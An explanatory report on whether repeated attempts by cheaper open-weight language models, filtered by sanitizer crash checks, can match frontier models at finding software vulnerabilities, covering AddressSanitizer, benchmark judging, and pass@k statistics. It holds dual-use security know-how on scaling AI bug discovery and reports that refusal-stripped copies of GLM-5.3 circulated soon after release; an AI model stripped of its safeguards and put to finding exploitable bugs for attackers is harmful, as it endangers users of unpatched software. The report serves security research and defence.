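# Repeated Attempts and Crash Checks: Can Weaker AI Models Match Stronger Ones at Finding Software Bugs?

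## Why many cheap attempts might replace a few good ones

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that an attacker could exploit. For decades people have done it by reading code and by fuzzing, or feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. In 2026 large language models also became good at it. That April, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

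The models that are best at finding bugs cost the most to run, and their developers limit who may use them for security work. Weaker models cost less, and some are available for anyone to download. A person with a weaker model might therefore try to make up the difference by running it dozens or hundreds of times and keeping only what works. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to tell good results from bad ones. For one large class of bug, this takes almost no effort, because a reproducible crash shows that the bug is real without anyone having to follow the model's reasoning.

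### Memory-safety bugs and proofs of concept

Programs written in C and C++ manage memory directly. To store a name, a programmer might reserve an eight-byte block of memory, called a buffer. If the program later copies in a twelve-letter name without checking its length, the last four letters are written to the memory next to the buffer. Nothing happens if that memory is unused, but if it holds a value the program relies on, such as the address of the code to run next, the program crashes or does something its author never intended. A memory-safety bug is any mistake that makes a program read or write memory it should not touch.

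Real cases are harder to see. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg's decoder keeps a table of which section of a video frame each part of the picture belongs to, and it reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no section". Ordinary video has a handful of sections per frame, but in a frame with more than 65,000, a real section receives the reserved number. The decoder then treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its buffer. The underlying mistake dates from 2003. A rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, and every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Mythos Preview found it.

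A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or small program that triggers the claimed bug. For FFmpeg, it would be a video file. Without a PoC, somebody has to read the code to judge the bug report. A crash check automates this judgment by running the PoC and accepting the finding only if the target crashes or a sanitizer reports a violation. A sanitizer is a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. A claimed bug that passes the crash check is a confirmed finding.

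Finding a bug is a different task from building an attack on it, and a PoC that crashes a program is far short of a break-in. The research institute Epoch AI warns against conflating the two tasks, and the models differ far more on the second. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws from the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But the team thinks the FFmpeg bug would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

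### How a language model looks for bugs

A language model on its own only produces text. To look for bugs, it needs a harness, which is the software that gives the model code, tools and tasks and handles its output.

Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness. It starts a container, a computing environment isolated from the internet and other systems, which holds the program and its source code. It then prompts the model to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, suggests a possible flaw, and runs the program to test the idea. If the test fails, it repeats these steps, adding debugging output where that helps. It finishes by either stating that it found no bug or providing a report and a PoC.

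The rest of the design is meant to make many attempts worthwhile. If every attempt started in the same place, many would find the same bug, so the team pointed each one at a different file. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain anything interesting. A file that only defined constants scored 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet scored 5, and the search started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another run of the model read each report and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial.

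Very little of this depends on which model is used. Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked*, by the web-hosting company's chief technology officer, describes a trial in which Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, tried to break out of the company's secure environment. It failed, but it mapped the parts of the system open to attack, built a test machine to reproduce its ideas, and wrote and ran its own fuzzer. So a cheaper model can take the same steps as an expensive one, but how often those steps succeed is an open question.

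### Open-weight and frontier models

A frontier model is one of the strongest models at a given time, and users can usually access it only through its developer. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, outside the developer's monitoring. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says open-weight models are attractive because users can host them privately, adapt them, and pay only for the computing power, and because no provider can alter or withdraw them. This openness also prevents developers from using many of the measures that detect and disrupt misuse of closed models.

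In late 2026 the frontier consists mainly of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for its users' hardest projects. Two Chinese systems stand out among open-weight models. One is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the startup Moonshot AI. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that they were out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

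The other is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and it may be the more important of the two for security work. In September, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, according to Crosley's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot, by contrast, removed security-related data from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own exploit test, down from 90.5% for a version from before the removal, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. So the best open-weight model for general work is not necessarily the best for finding bugs.

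Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, with separate rates for what the model reads and writes. The frontier rates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the price tracker page *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Willison (2026) gives the other two in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* and notes that Kimi costs half as much as Opus 5.5.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
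|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4 | $20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $2 | $10 |

An attempt that reads a million tokens and writes a hundred thousand would cost $12 with Fable 5.2 and $3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, ignoring discounts for text the model has already processed. That gives a rough starting price ratio of four to one, where the price ratio is the full cost of one attempt with the stronger model divided by that of one attempt with the weaker. The ratio depends on how many tokens each model uses as well as on token prices. If the weaker model needs twice as many tokens for the same task, the ratio falls to two to one. A smaller open-weight model could raise it well above four to one.

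### Trading skill for attempts

Two runs of a language model on the same task usually differ, because the software picks each token partly at random. In a search for bugs, one run may go straight to the faulty function, while another may use all its allotted computation on a harmless one. An attempt is one such run, started afresh with no information from the others.

Suppose a weak model finds a particular bug in one attempt out of twenty. If the attempts are independent and the odds stay the same, it has a 64% chance of finding the bug at least once in twenty attempts and a 95% chance in sixty. (Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k.) A stronger model that finds the same bug half the time has a 94% chance after four attempts. In this hypothetical case, the weak model is the better buy only if a strong-model attempt costs more than fifteen times as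 much as a weak-model attempt, and the ratio in the table is four to one.

Without a crash check, using the weak model is much less practical. Its sixty attempts might produce dozens of plausible reports, about three of them true, and an expert would have to read them all. Web applications present roughly this problem, because a typical bug lets one user see another's data without causing a crash. Vercel's tool searches for such flaws, and the company advises reviewing every finding by hand. With memory bugs, failed attempts use tokens and machine time but don't need human review. Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg at the time of writing, which they credit to the sanitizer.

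People with frontier models also rely on many attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The attempt that found the most serious bug, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, cost less than $50. The researchers note that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would succeed. A fair test should therefore compare two budgets, each spent on as many attempts as it will buy, rather than judge the stronger model by its best single run.

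One of their experiments shows roughly how far behind a weaker model starts. They ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both older and weaker than Mythos Preview, each produced some 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Two or three attempts per entry point might close that gap, provided the extra attempts crash new programs rather than the same ones. Mythos Preview also reached the top grade, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets, and the older models reached it on none. More attempts would not help the older models there if their success rate is zero, but with only one attempt per entry point, the experiment cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one.

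### Why defenders get the strongest models first

The answer matters because developers have started to restrict access to their strongest security models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organizations in its Daybreak Access program and kept the most powerful security abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Even Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts that short delay with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

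Restrictions also apply to the models on general sale. Anthropic's safeguards redirect many security questions from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, and approved security teams can apply for its unrestricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra launched with stricter safeguards that may hinder some legitimate vulnerability research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Outsiders may therefore be unable to buy frontier attempts for vulnerability research at any price. That leaves downloaded models, and the refusals trained into them do not last long. Crosley reports that copies of GLM-5.3 edited to stop refusing were public within days of its release.

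A head start helps defenders because repairs are slow. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found, and anyone else who finds an unpatched bug can exploit it. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credited Glasswing's defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but also wrote that openly available models of similar ability had arrived. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier.

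A published figure like that may overstate how much time defenders have. It measures the equal-attempt lag, the time until open-weight models match a frontier model given the same number of attempts. Someone who can afford many attempts cares more about the equal-budget lag, the time until open-weight models match its results for the same money. Cheap repetition could make that lag shorter.

Two considerations weigh against this. First, defenders can also run cheap models many times on their own code, which they know better than attackers do. Second, bug finding was only part of the fear behind Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited release. Many cheap attempts that matched Mythos Preview at producing crashes would not have matched it at building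 complete attacks.

### What a judge of the claim has to settle

The claim that cheap attempts can replace a better model involves smaller questions, and the later ones depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

1. What does a crash confirm about a claimed bug, and what does it leave open?
2. How should success over many attempts be measured, and how fast does it grow as attempts are added?
3. Is it better to repeat one cheap model or to mix several that fail in different ways?
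4. What does one confirmed bug cost with each kind of model, once the failed attempts are on the bill?
5. How quickly do new bugs run out as spending grows?
6. Are there bugs that a weaker model will not find however often it tries?
7. How much help did the weaker model get in the published experiments, for instance from a harness that pointed it at the right file?
8. How many months of the open-weight lag do repeated attempts remove?

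## What a crash confirms and what it leaves open

A memory-safety bug may or may not crash a program, depending on how memory is laid out in that run. The crash may also come long after the mistake, in an unrelated part of the code. Sanitizers avoid most of this unpredictability by stopping the program when the bad access occurs. Google engineers introduced AddressSanitizer, a standard sanitizer for C and C++, in 2012.

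### How AddressSanitizer catches a bad write

AddressSanitizer has two parts. The compiler inserts a short check before the program's reads and writes, and a special memory allocator records which addresses the program may use. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues explain how the two work together in *AddressSanitizer*. For example, a program might reserve a 16-byte buffer and then write to index 16, which is one past the last valid index, 15, because counting starts at 0.

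1. The allocator reserves the buffer, say at addresses 1,000 to 1,015, and adds a guard zone of at least 32 bytes on each side. The program has no business touching the guard zones.
2. A separate area called shadow memory holds one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight, a value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative value means that it may use none. The buffer fills two groups of eight exactly, so its two shadow bytes are 0. Those of the guard zones are negative.
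3. Index 16 is address 1,016. Before the write, the inserted check divides the address by eight and adds a fixed offset, which gives the location of the matching shadow byte. The value there is negative, so the program stops and prints a report.
4. If the program had instead released the buffer, the allocator would have marked all of it as off limits and put it in quarantine, a queue that delays the reuse of freed memory. A later access through an old pointer would then fail the same check.

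Values from 1 to 7 are used for buffers that only partly fill their last group. A 13-byte buffer has shadow bytes 0 and 5, and a write to index 13 fails because that is the sixth byte of the second group, where only five are valid.

The report gives the line of code that made the bad access and the places where the program allocated and freed the memory. The program also exits with an error code at the first violation, so a script can accept or reject a PoC from the exit code alone. Programs run about half as fast with these checks, according to the LLVM compiler project's manual, *AddressSanitizer*.

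Serebryany and colleagues state that the tool has no false positives now that they have fixed a few early conflicts with compiler optimizations. The LLVM manual describes one exception, for checks on containers such as resizable arrays, which can report errors that don't exist when only part of a program has the inserted code. Missed bugs are more common. A write can jump over the guard zone and land in another valid buffer, or the program can use freed memory after it has left quarantine. These misses matter less when a model makes many attempts, because another attempt may trigger the same bug in a way the sanitizer catches.

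### Counterparts for Linux, Windows and Java

The Linux kernel has its own version, KASAN. Its main debugging mode uses the same shadow values and the same kind of quarantine, according to the kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* page.

AddressSanitizer needs the source code because the compiler has to insert the checks, but outsiders who test Windows drivers usually have only the finished program. Windows includes a tool for this situation, Driver Verifier, which can give each of a driver's memory allocations its own page, the smallest block of memory that the processor can protect. According to Microsoft's *Special pool memory corruption detection in Driver Verifier*, the tool normally places the allocation at the very end of its page and makes the next page inaccessible. A write past the end then halts Windows at once. The supply of these pages is limited. Once it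 runs out, Windows raises no error and places further allocations in ordinary memory, where a bug can go unnoticed.

Java programs rarely corrupt memory, because the language checks array bounds. Their typical flaws let an attacker's input reach a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a system command. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, has sanitizers that monitor those operations. One raises an alarm when an input makes the program run a command with a particular made-up name, which no normal input would do.

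A rule like that gives few false alarms but is hard to satisfy. Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, ran the fuzzer Jazzer on 54 known vulnerabilities, using 50 processor cores for a day on each test program. Jazzer reached the sensitive operation in 29 cases but triggered the sanitizer in only eight, so 21 real flaws that it reached went undetected. The team's own system, which adds language models to the fuzzer, triggered the sanitizer for 41 of the 54.

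### Real crashes with the wrong culprit

A sanitizer can accurately report a memory error that was not caused by a bug in the code under test. This usually happens because a library cannot run on its own, so somebody has to write a small program, or wrapper, that passes input to its functions. Fuzzing researchers call this program a fuzz harness or fuzz driver. If the library's documentation asks for a buffer of at least 100 bytes and the wrapper supplies 50, the sanitizer will correctly report an overflow inside the library, but the mistake is in the wrapper.

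This happens very often when language models write the wrappers. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) reports 199 unique crashes and attributes 168 of them to misuse of the library, although it counted every ambiguous case as misuse. A later system in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) triggered 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes came from calling a library's internal functions with the wrong buffer sizes, or before the library had done the necessary setup.

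Better analysis after a crash greatly reduces false positives. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that 20% of its system's findings were false positives after automated review, compared with 94% to more than 99% for three earlier tools. In 12 of the remaining errors, the reviewing model had failed to find the rules for valid use in the library's documentation. When the researchers gave 20 misjudged cases to another model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it got 14 right. This part of the check therefore still depends on a model's skill, which people who use many cheap attempts hope to rely on less.

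False reports of this kind have already wasted maintainers' time. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes contacting the maintainers of 50 open-source projects about AI-generated wrappers and bug reports. The maintainers' main worry was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many reports in which the sanitizer output was convincing but a faulty wrapper had caused the crash. The paper recommends that a wrapper call the library in a valid order and through its public functions, since internal code may rely on checks that those functions make first.

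The problem largely disappears when the PoC is given to a complete program through an input an attacker could use. A video player, for instance, should not crash on any video file, even a malformed one. Two projects that both advertise "sanitizer-confirmed" bugs can therefore have very different error rates, depending on whether a model wrote the code that calls the target.

### How DeepBinary confirms a finding

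Careful testers do more than run the PoC once and look for a crash. DeepBinary, a University of Illinois benchmark, uses a fuller procedure. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models twelve Windows kernel components, without source code, and asked for every distinct crash they could cause. The models submitted 334 reports, each of which was supposed to contain a PoC, the scripts to build and run it, and a written explanation of the bug. An automated judge then decided which reports to count.

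The judge first rebuilds each PoC and runs it on four fresh virtual machines, under an ordinary user account. A model may have spent hours changing its own test machine, and a crash that depends on those changes would not occur elsewhere. The judge also attaches its own debugger and counts only the crashes that the debugger records, so a model gets no credit for describing a crash that never happened.

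Four replays are useful because some bugs cause a crash only occasionally. A PoC that works half the time has a 94% chance of crashing at least one machine in four, and one that works a quarter of the time has a 68% chance. Kim and colleagues accepted 248 unique findings, of which 186 crashed all four machines and 62 crashed between one and three. A single replay would have reproduced about 89% of the accepted reports. Requiring a crash on all four machines would have cut the 248 findings to 189, even if a duplicate report's PoC could meet the requirement for a finding.

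Two of the four machines normally run Driver Verifier and two do not, because its checks change the timing and memory layout that some crashes depend on. Of the 262 accepted reports that the judge tested both ways, five crashed only with Driver Verifier and 19 crashed only without it, so testing only with Driver Verifier would have missed those 19.

The judge rejected 58 reports. In 24 cases the PoC ran without a verified crash, in 21 it failed to build, and in 12 the report lacked a required file. In the remaining case, the crash came before the operation that the report gave as its cause. Some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs, since ten failed only because the build ran past the time limit. A strict check rejects some good attempts, and a model that writes untidy PoCs will look worse at finding bugs than it is.

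#### Testing on a patched version

If developers have already fixed a bug, a tester can also run the PoC on the versions from before and after the fix. A crash on only the old version links the PoC to that bug, while a crash on both suggests a different bug. CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro, two other benchmarks, flag PoCs that still crash the patched version.

A new bug has no patch to test against, so DeepBinary uses a later version of Windows instead. Kim and colleagues reran all 248 PoCs on a build nine months newer, and 110 still crashed it. They matched the other 138 by hand to the updates that had stopped them. A PoC that stops working does not prove that the bug is gone. The update had repaired the reported defect in 48 of the 54 most serious findings whose PoCs no longer caused a crash. In the other six, it had only blocked the PoC elsewhere along its path.

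#### Matching the crash to the explanation

A model can cause a real crash but explain it incorrectly. Developers who trusted that explanation would repair the wrong code. To catch such errors, DeepBinary's judge has a language model, GPT-6 Sol, compare the written explanation with the debugger's records from the four replays. GPT-6 Sol does not receive the PoC's code or the finder's notes, so the explanation has to make sense without them.

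Kim and colleagues tested this step by pairing 30 real crashes with false explanations. Ten blamed another bug in the same component, ten blamed a bug in a different component, and ten put the fault at a step that did not fit the evidence. GPT-6 Sol judged each pair nine times and rejected the false explanation every time. Claude Opus 5 accepted a false explanation in four of its 270 judgments. A version of GPT-6 Sol that could investigate the Windows code itself did slightly worse, accepting a false explanation five times, each time after finding a real bug that was not the one in the report.

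The researchers wrote the false explanations themselves, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. GPT-6 Sol was also one of the models being tested, and it submitted the most reports. Human reviewers checked the judge's decisions in the main experiment and overturned only one of its 277 acceptances.

#### Counting each bug once

Many attempts at the same program will find the same bug, so duplicates have to be removed before counting. Fuzzing tools usually do this by comparing call stacks, the lists of functions that were running when the program crashed. But this method can count one bug several times if it crashes the program in different places, and it can merge two bugs that crash it inside the same shared function. DeepBinary's judge instead treats two reports as one bug if a single minimal fix would stop both PoCs.

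Kim and colleagues collected 48 reports of ten known bugs. Grouping the reports by call stack gave 20 apparent bugs, because seven of the ten bugs produced more than one stack. In one file system, five models triggered the same bug with four different stacks. The judge matched all 48 reports to the correct bugs.

That test did not include separate bugs with similar crashes, which a judge might merge by mistake. Human reviewers undid none of the judge's 27 merges in the main experiment but seven of 70 in a second one. Overcounting bugs is probably a worse danger than undercounting them when comparing cheap and expensive models, because the side that makes more attempts produces more duplicates, and a count by call stack would credit some of them as new discoveries.

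### Exploitability, reach and severity

Confirming a bug does not show what an attacker could do with it, so DeepBinary's judge estimates the impact separately, based on the kind of bad access and how an attacker would reach it. The judge put 70 of the 248 findings in the mildest class, bugs that only crash the machine. It estimated that another 114 could expose information and that the remaining 64 could corrupt memory in ways that might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. Microsoft's reward program pays up to $8,000 for a bug that gives an ordinary user full control of the system and $500 for a plain crash, so one model could find more bugs than another even though its findings are worth less in total.

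These classes are estimates too, because nobody built working attacks to test them. On 30 public vulnerability reports, GPT-6 Sol's classification agreed with the vendor's in 95% of judgments. In every error, it rated a bug that could give an attacker higher privileges as only an information leak. Sanitizer reports can also mislabel bugs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, KASAN's bug titles are "best-effort" and the actual type of bug may be different.

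A crash also doesn't show how easily an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use. DeepBinary partly addresses this by accepting only PoCs that work under Windows' default settings. Even so, three quarters of its findings are in components that read disk images, so the victim would first have to open an attacker's disk image or plug in an attacker's USB drive. Attackers can reach the network components without either step, but the models found far fewer bugs there.

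### Bugs that never crash

Some serious flaws involve no misuse of memory and don't make the software crash. For example, a hospital website that shows any patient's record to anyone who changes a number in the address bar has an authorization error. An online shop that lets a customer claim the same refund twice has a logic error.

Many cryptographic errors also don't cause a crash. A program that skips a step when verifying digital signatures may accept a forged one and continue normally. Another program might encrypt two messages with the same random number, which is safe to use only once. The output looks like any other encrypted text, but an eavesdropper may be able to read it. Cryptographic code written in C can also contain memory bugs, which a sanitizer will catch.

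Testers can make some of these flaws checkable by writing a rule that the program must never break. Jazzer's sanitizers do this for Java, and a benchmark called MobileCybench does something similar for Android, with probes that detect when a security property is broken. But a person has to write each rule and can cover only the violations they foresee. For a rule such as "patients may see only their own records", that person also has to know what the application is for. Nobody has to know a program's purpose to use AddressSanitizer, because writing past the end of a buffer is wrong in every program.

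The usual check excludes even some bugs that stop a machine. DeepBinary, for example, does not count inputs that make Windows hang or run out of resources, although an attacker could use either to take a computer out of service.

### The limit set by an imperfect check

Extra attempts give a model more chances to find the bug, but they also give a bad attempt more chances to slip past the check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked out what follows from this. Let r be the probability that one attempt finds the bug, and s the probability that the check rejects an attempt that did not find it. Each attempt then has a probability of (1 − r)(1 − s) of producing a false confirmation. If the check accepts every correct attempt, the share of confirmations that are true is

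r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts produce more confirmations of both kinds, in the same proportion as before.

If 1% of bad attempts pass the check, 1,000 attempts on a difficult bug yield about ten false confirmations. How much these matter depends on the model. The table applies the formula to 1,000 attempts by three imaginary models, with a check that passes either 1% or 0.01% of bad attempts.

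| Chance of finding the bug per attempt | True confirmations | False, if 1% of bad attempts pass | Share true | False, if 0.01% pass | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 99% | 0.05 | 99.99% |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 84% | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 9% | 0.1 | 91% |

The choice between the two checks makes little difference to the strongest model's results. The weakest model needs the better check, because without it someone has to separate one real bug from ten false ones. In a program that contains no bug, every confirmation is false, whichever model produced it.

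Stroebl and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments with models from 2024 and earlier. They had the models write short Python programs, kept the ones that passed basic tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which were correct. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, no matter how many attempts they made.

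A program that passed the basic tests on a later attempt was also less likely to be correct than one that passed early, because the easy tasks were soon solved and the hard ones remained. The paper's formulas give the odds for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. About a quarter of its wrong programs passed the tests. Its first attempt at a task had a 56% chance of passing with a correct program and an 11% chance of passing with a wrong one. If the tests rejected its first two attempts, the third was more likely to pass with a wrong program (21%) than with a correct one (15%).

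A crash check should do much better than those tests, at least when the PoC enters the program as an attacker would. Most failed attempts cause no crash, so the check rejects them. The models in the experiment also stopped at the first result that passed, whereas bug hunters can keep every confirmed finding and examine it further. But repeating the same check helps only with chance failures, because a crash caused by a faulty wrapper will reproduce on all four machines.

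Nobody has measured the error rate of such a check precisely enough for searches with thousands of attempts. DeepBinary's judge caught all 30 false explanations in its test, but a judge that misses nearly one in ten would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a test that small. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one bad report in a thousand gets through, testers would need about 3,000 known bad reports, and the judge would have to reject them all.

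## Measuring success over many attempts

Once a crash check can separate good attempts from bad ones, the value of running a weak model many times depends on how fast its chance of success grows with more attempts. For a single bug, this growth depends only on p, the probability that one attempt finds the bug. For a collection of bugs, it also depends on how much p varies from bug to bug, so the average p can be very misleading.

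### The chance of at least one success

If attempts are independent and each finds the bug with probability p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a 95% chance of at least one success, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, has to drop to 5%. A model with p = 2% needs 149 attempts, and a model with p = 40% needs six. The weaker model therefore needs about 25 times as many attempts, although its success rate is only 20 times lower. When p is small, the number of attempts needed is about 3/p.

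The average number of attempts needed for a first success is lower but less useful for planning. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the average is 50 attempts, yet there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts all fail.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

In practice, p is unknown, so a tester runs the model n times and counts c successes. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and the tester runs it twice. Both runs fail a quarter of the time, and the formula gives 0%. Exactly one run succeeds half the time, which gives 75%, and both succeed a quarter of the time, which gives 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

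Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced an estimate that avoids this error. It uses the recorded attempts directly: of all the ways to pick k attempts out of the n, what share includes at least one success? If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n, then C(n − c, k) of those picks contain only failures, and the estimate is

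1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the two-run example, this gives 0% if both runs fail and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct 75%.

The estimate works only for k up to n, and it is very noisy when k is close to n. If one of 100 runs succeeds, the estimated pass@100 is 100%, but a true success rate of 1% per run would give 63%. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem and reported results for up to 100 attempts.

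### Heelan's test of o3

A well-known test from 2025 shows how informative such numbers can be. The security researcher Sean Heelan had found a use-after-free bug by hand in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. A bug of this kind lets a program keep using memory it has already released. As Heelan (2025) describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, he then checked whether OpenAI's o3 model could find the same bug. He gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for use-after-free bugs, and ran it 100 times.

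The model found the bug in eight of 100 runs. The estimate above gives a pass@10 of 58%, and at a success rate of 8%, it would take 36 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once. But eight successes in 100 runs are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%, which would mean a pass@10 between 30% and 81%.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in three of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan interpreted the first result as a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3. That may be right, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. Sonnet 3.5's failures are also weak evidence that it could not find the bug, since a model with a 3% success rate has a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

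The runs also produced 28 false reports, and in 66 runs o3 concluded that the code had no bug. With the eight successes, these counts add up to 102 for 100 runs, so either some runs produced more than one report or one of the counts is slightly off. o3 had no tools and could not run anything, so no crash check filtered the reports. Someone who made 36 attempts would expect to read about ten false reports and three true ones. A crash check might have lowered the success rate below 8%, because a correct report would have counted only if the model could also build a working PoC.

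Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all of the server's commands. It found the known bug in only one of 100 runs. The other reports included a similar bug that Heelan had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. He estimated that this test produced about 50 false reports for every true one. One success in 100 runs gives only a very rough estimate of how many runs are needed for a 95% chance of finding the bug, which could be as few as 54 or close to 12,000.

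### When bugs differ in difficulty

Heelan measured the success rate on one bug, but most published figures are averages over many. Suppose a model's average success rate on a set of bugs is 2%. If it has a 2% chance of finding each bug per attempt, 149 attempts on each should find 95% of them. If it has a 4% chance on half the bugs and no chance on the other half, the average is still 2%, but 149 attempts find only 50% of the bugs. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the model has already found nearly every bug it can.

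The table compares these two cases with a third, in which p varies smoothly and many bugs are very hard. All three have the same average p.

| Spread of p across bugs | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 149 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bug at 2% | 2% | 18% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Half at 4%, half at 0 | 2% | 17% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Smooth spread, many very hard bugs | 2% | 16% | 63% | 85% | 95% |

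A test with only ten attempts per bug would struggle to tell the three cases apart, even though they lead to very different conclusions about the value of 1,000 attempts. For the same average success rate, coverage is always lower when the rate varies between bugs, because extra attempts on the easy bugs are wasted.

Results from Chen and colleagues showed this pattern in 2021. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of short programming problems on the first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them, but Codex had solved only 70.2% after 100 attempts. Three example problems in the paper had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

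The same pattern appears in bug finding with a crash check. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 known Linux kernel bugs and asked it to write a PoC for each. Its PoCs crashed the kernel for 56 bugs in the first run and 52 in the second. The two runs together covered only 63 bugs, because 45 bugs succeeded both times. If every bug had the same 54% chance, two runs would have covered about 79 and three runs about 90. A third run on the 37 bugs that had failed both times added one more, and further runs added none.

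The type of bug explains some of this. In the first run, the model reproduced 14 of the 16 bugs that access memory outside a buffer, but only 42 of the 82 that use or release memory after it has already been freed. It also reproduced just seven of the 24 race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the total stops growing after three runs. This may be too strong, since they stopped when repetition brought no new successes. If each of the 36 remaining bugs had a 5% chance of success per attempt, one more run over all of them would find nothing about 16% of the time. The results show that the easy gains end quickly, but they don't rule out occasional successes over hundreds of attempts.

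### Why coverage follows a power law

The smooth case in the table uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe how a probability varies across a group. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). A small α means that many of the bugs have a success rate close to zero. The expected share of bugs still missed after k attempts is a product of k fractions:
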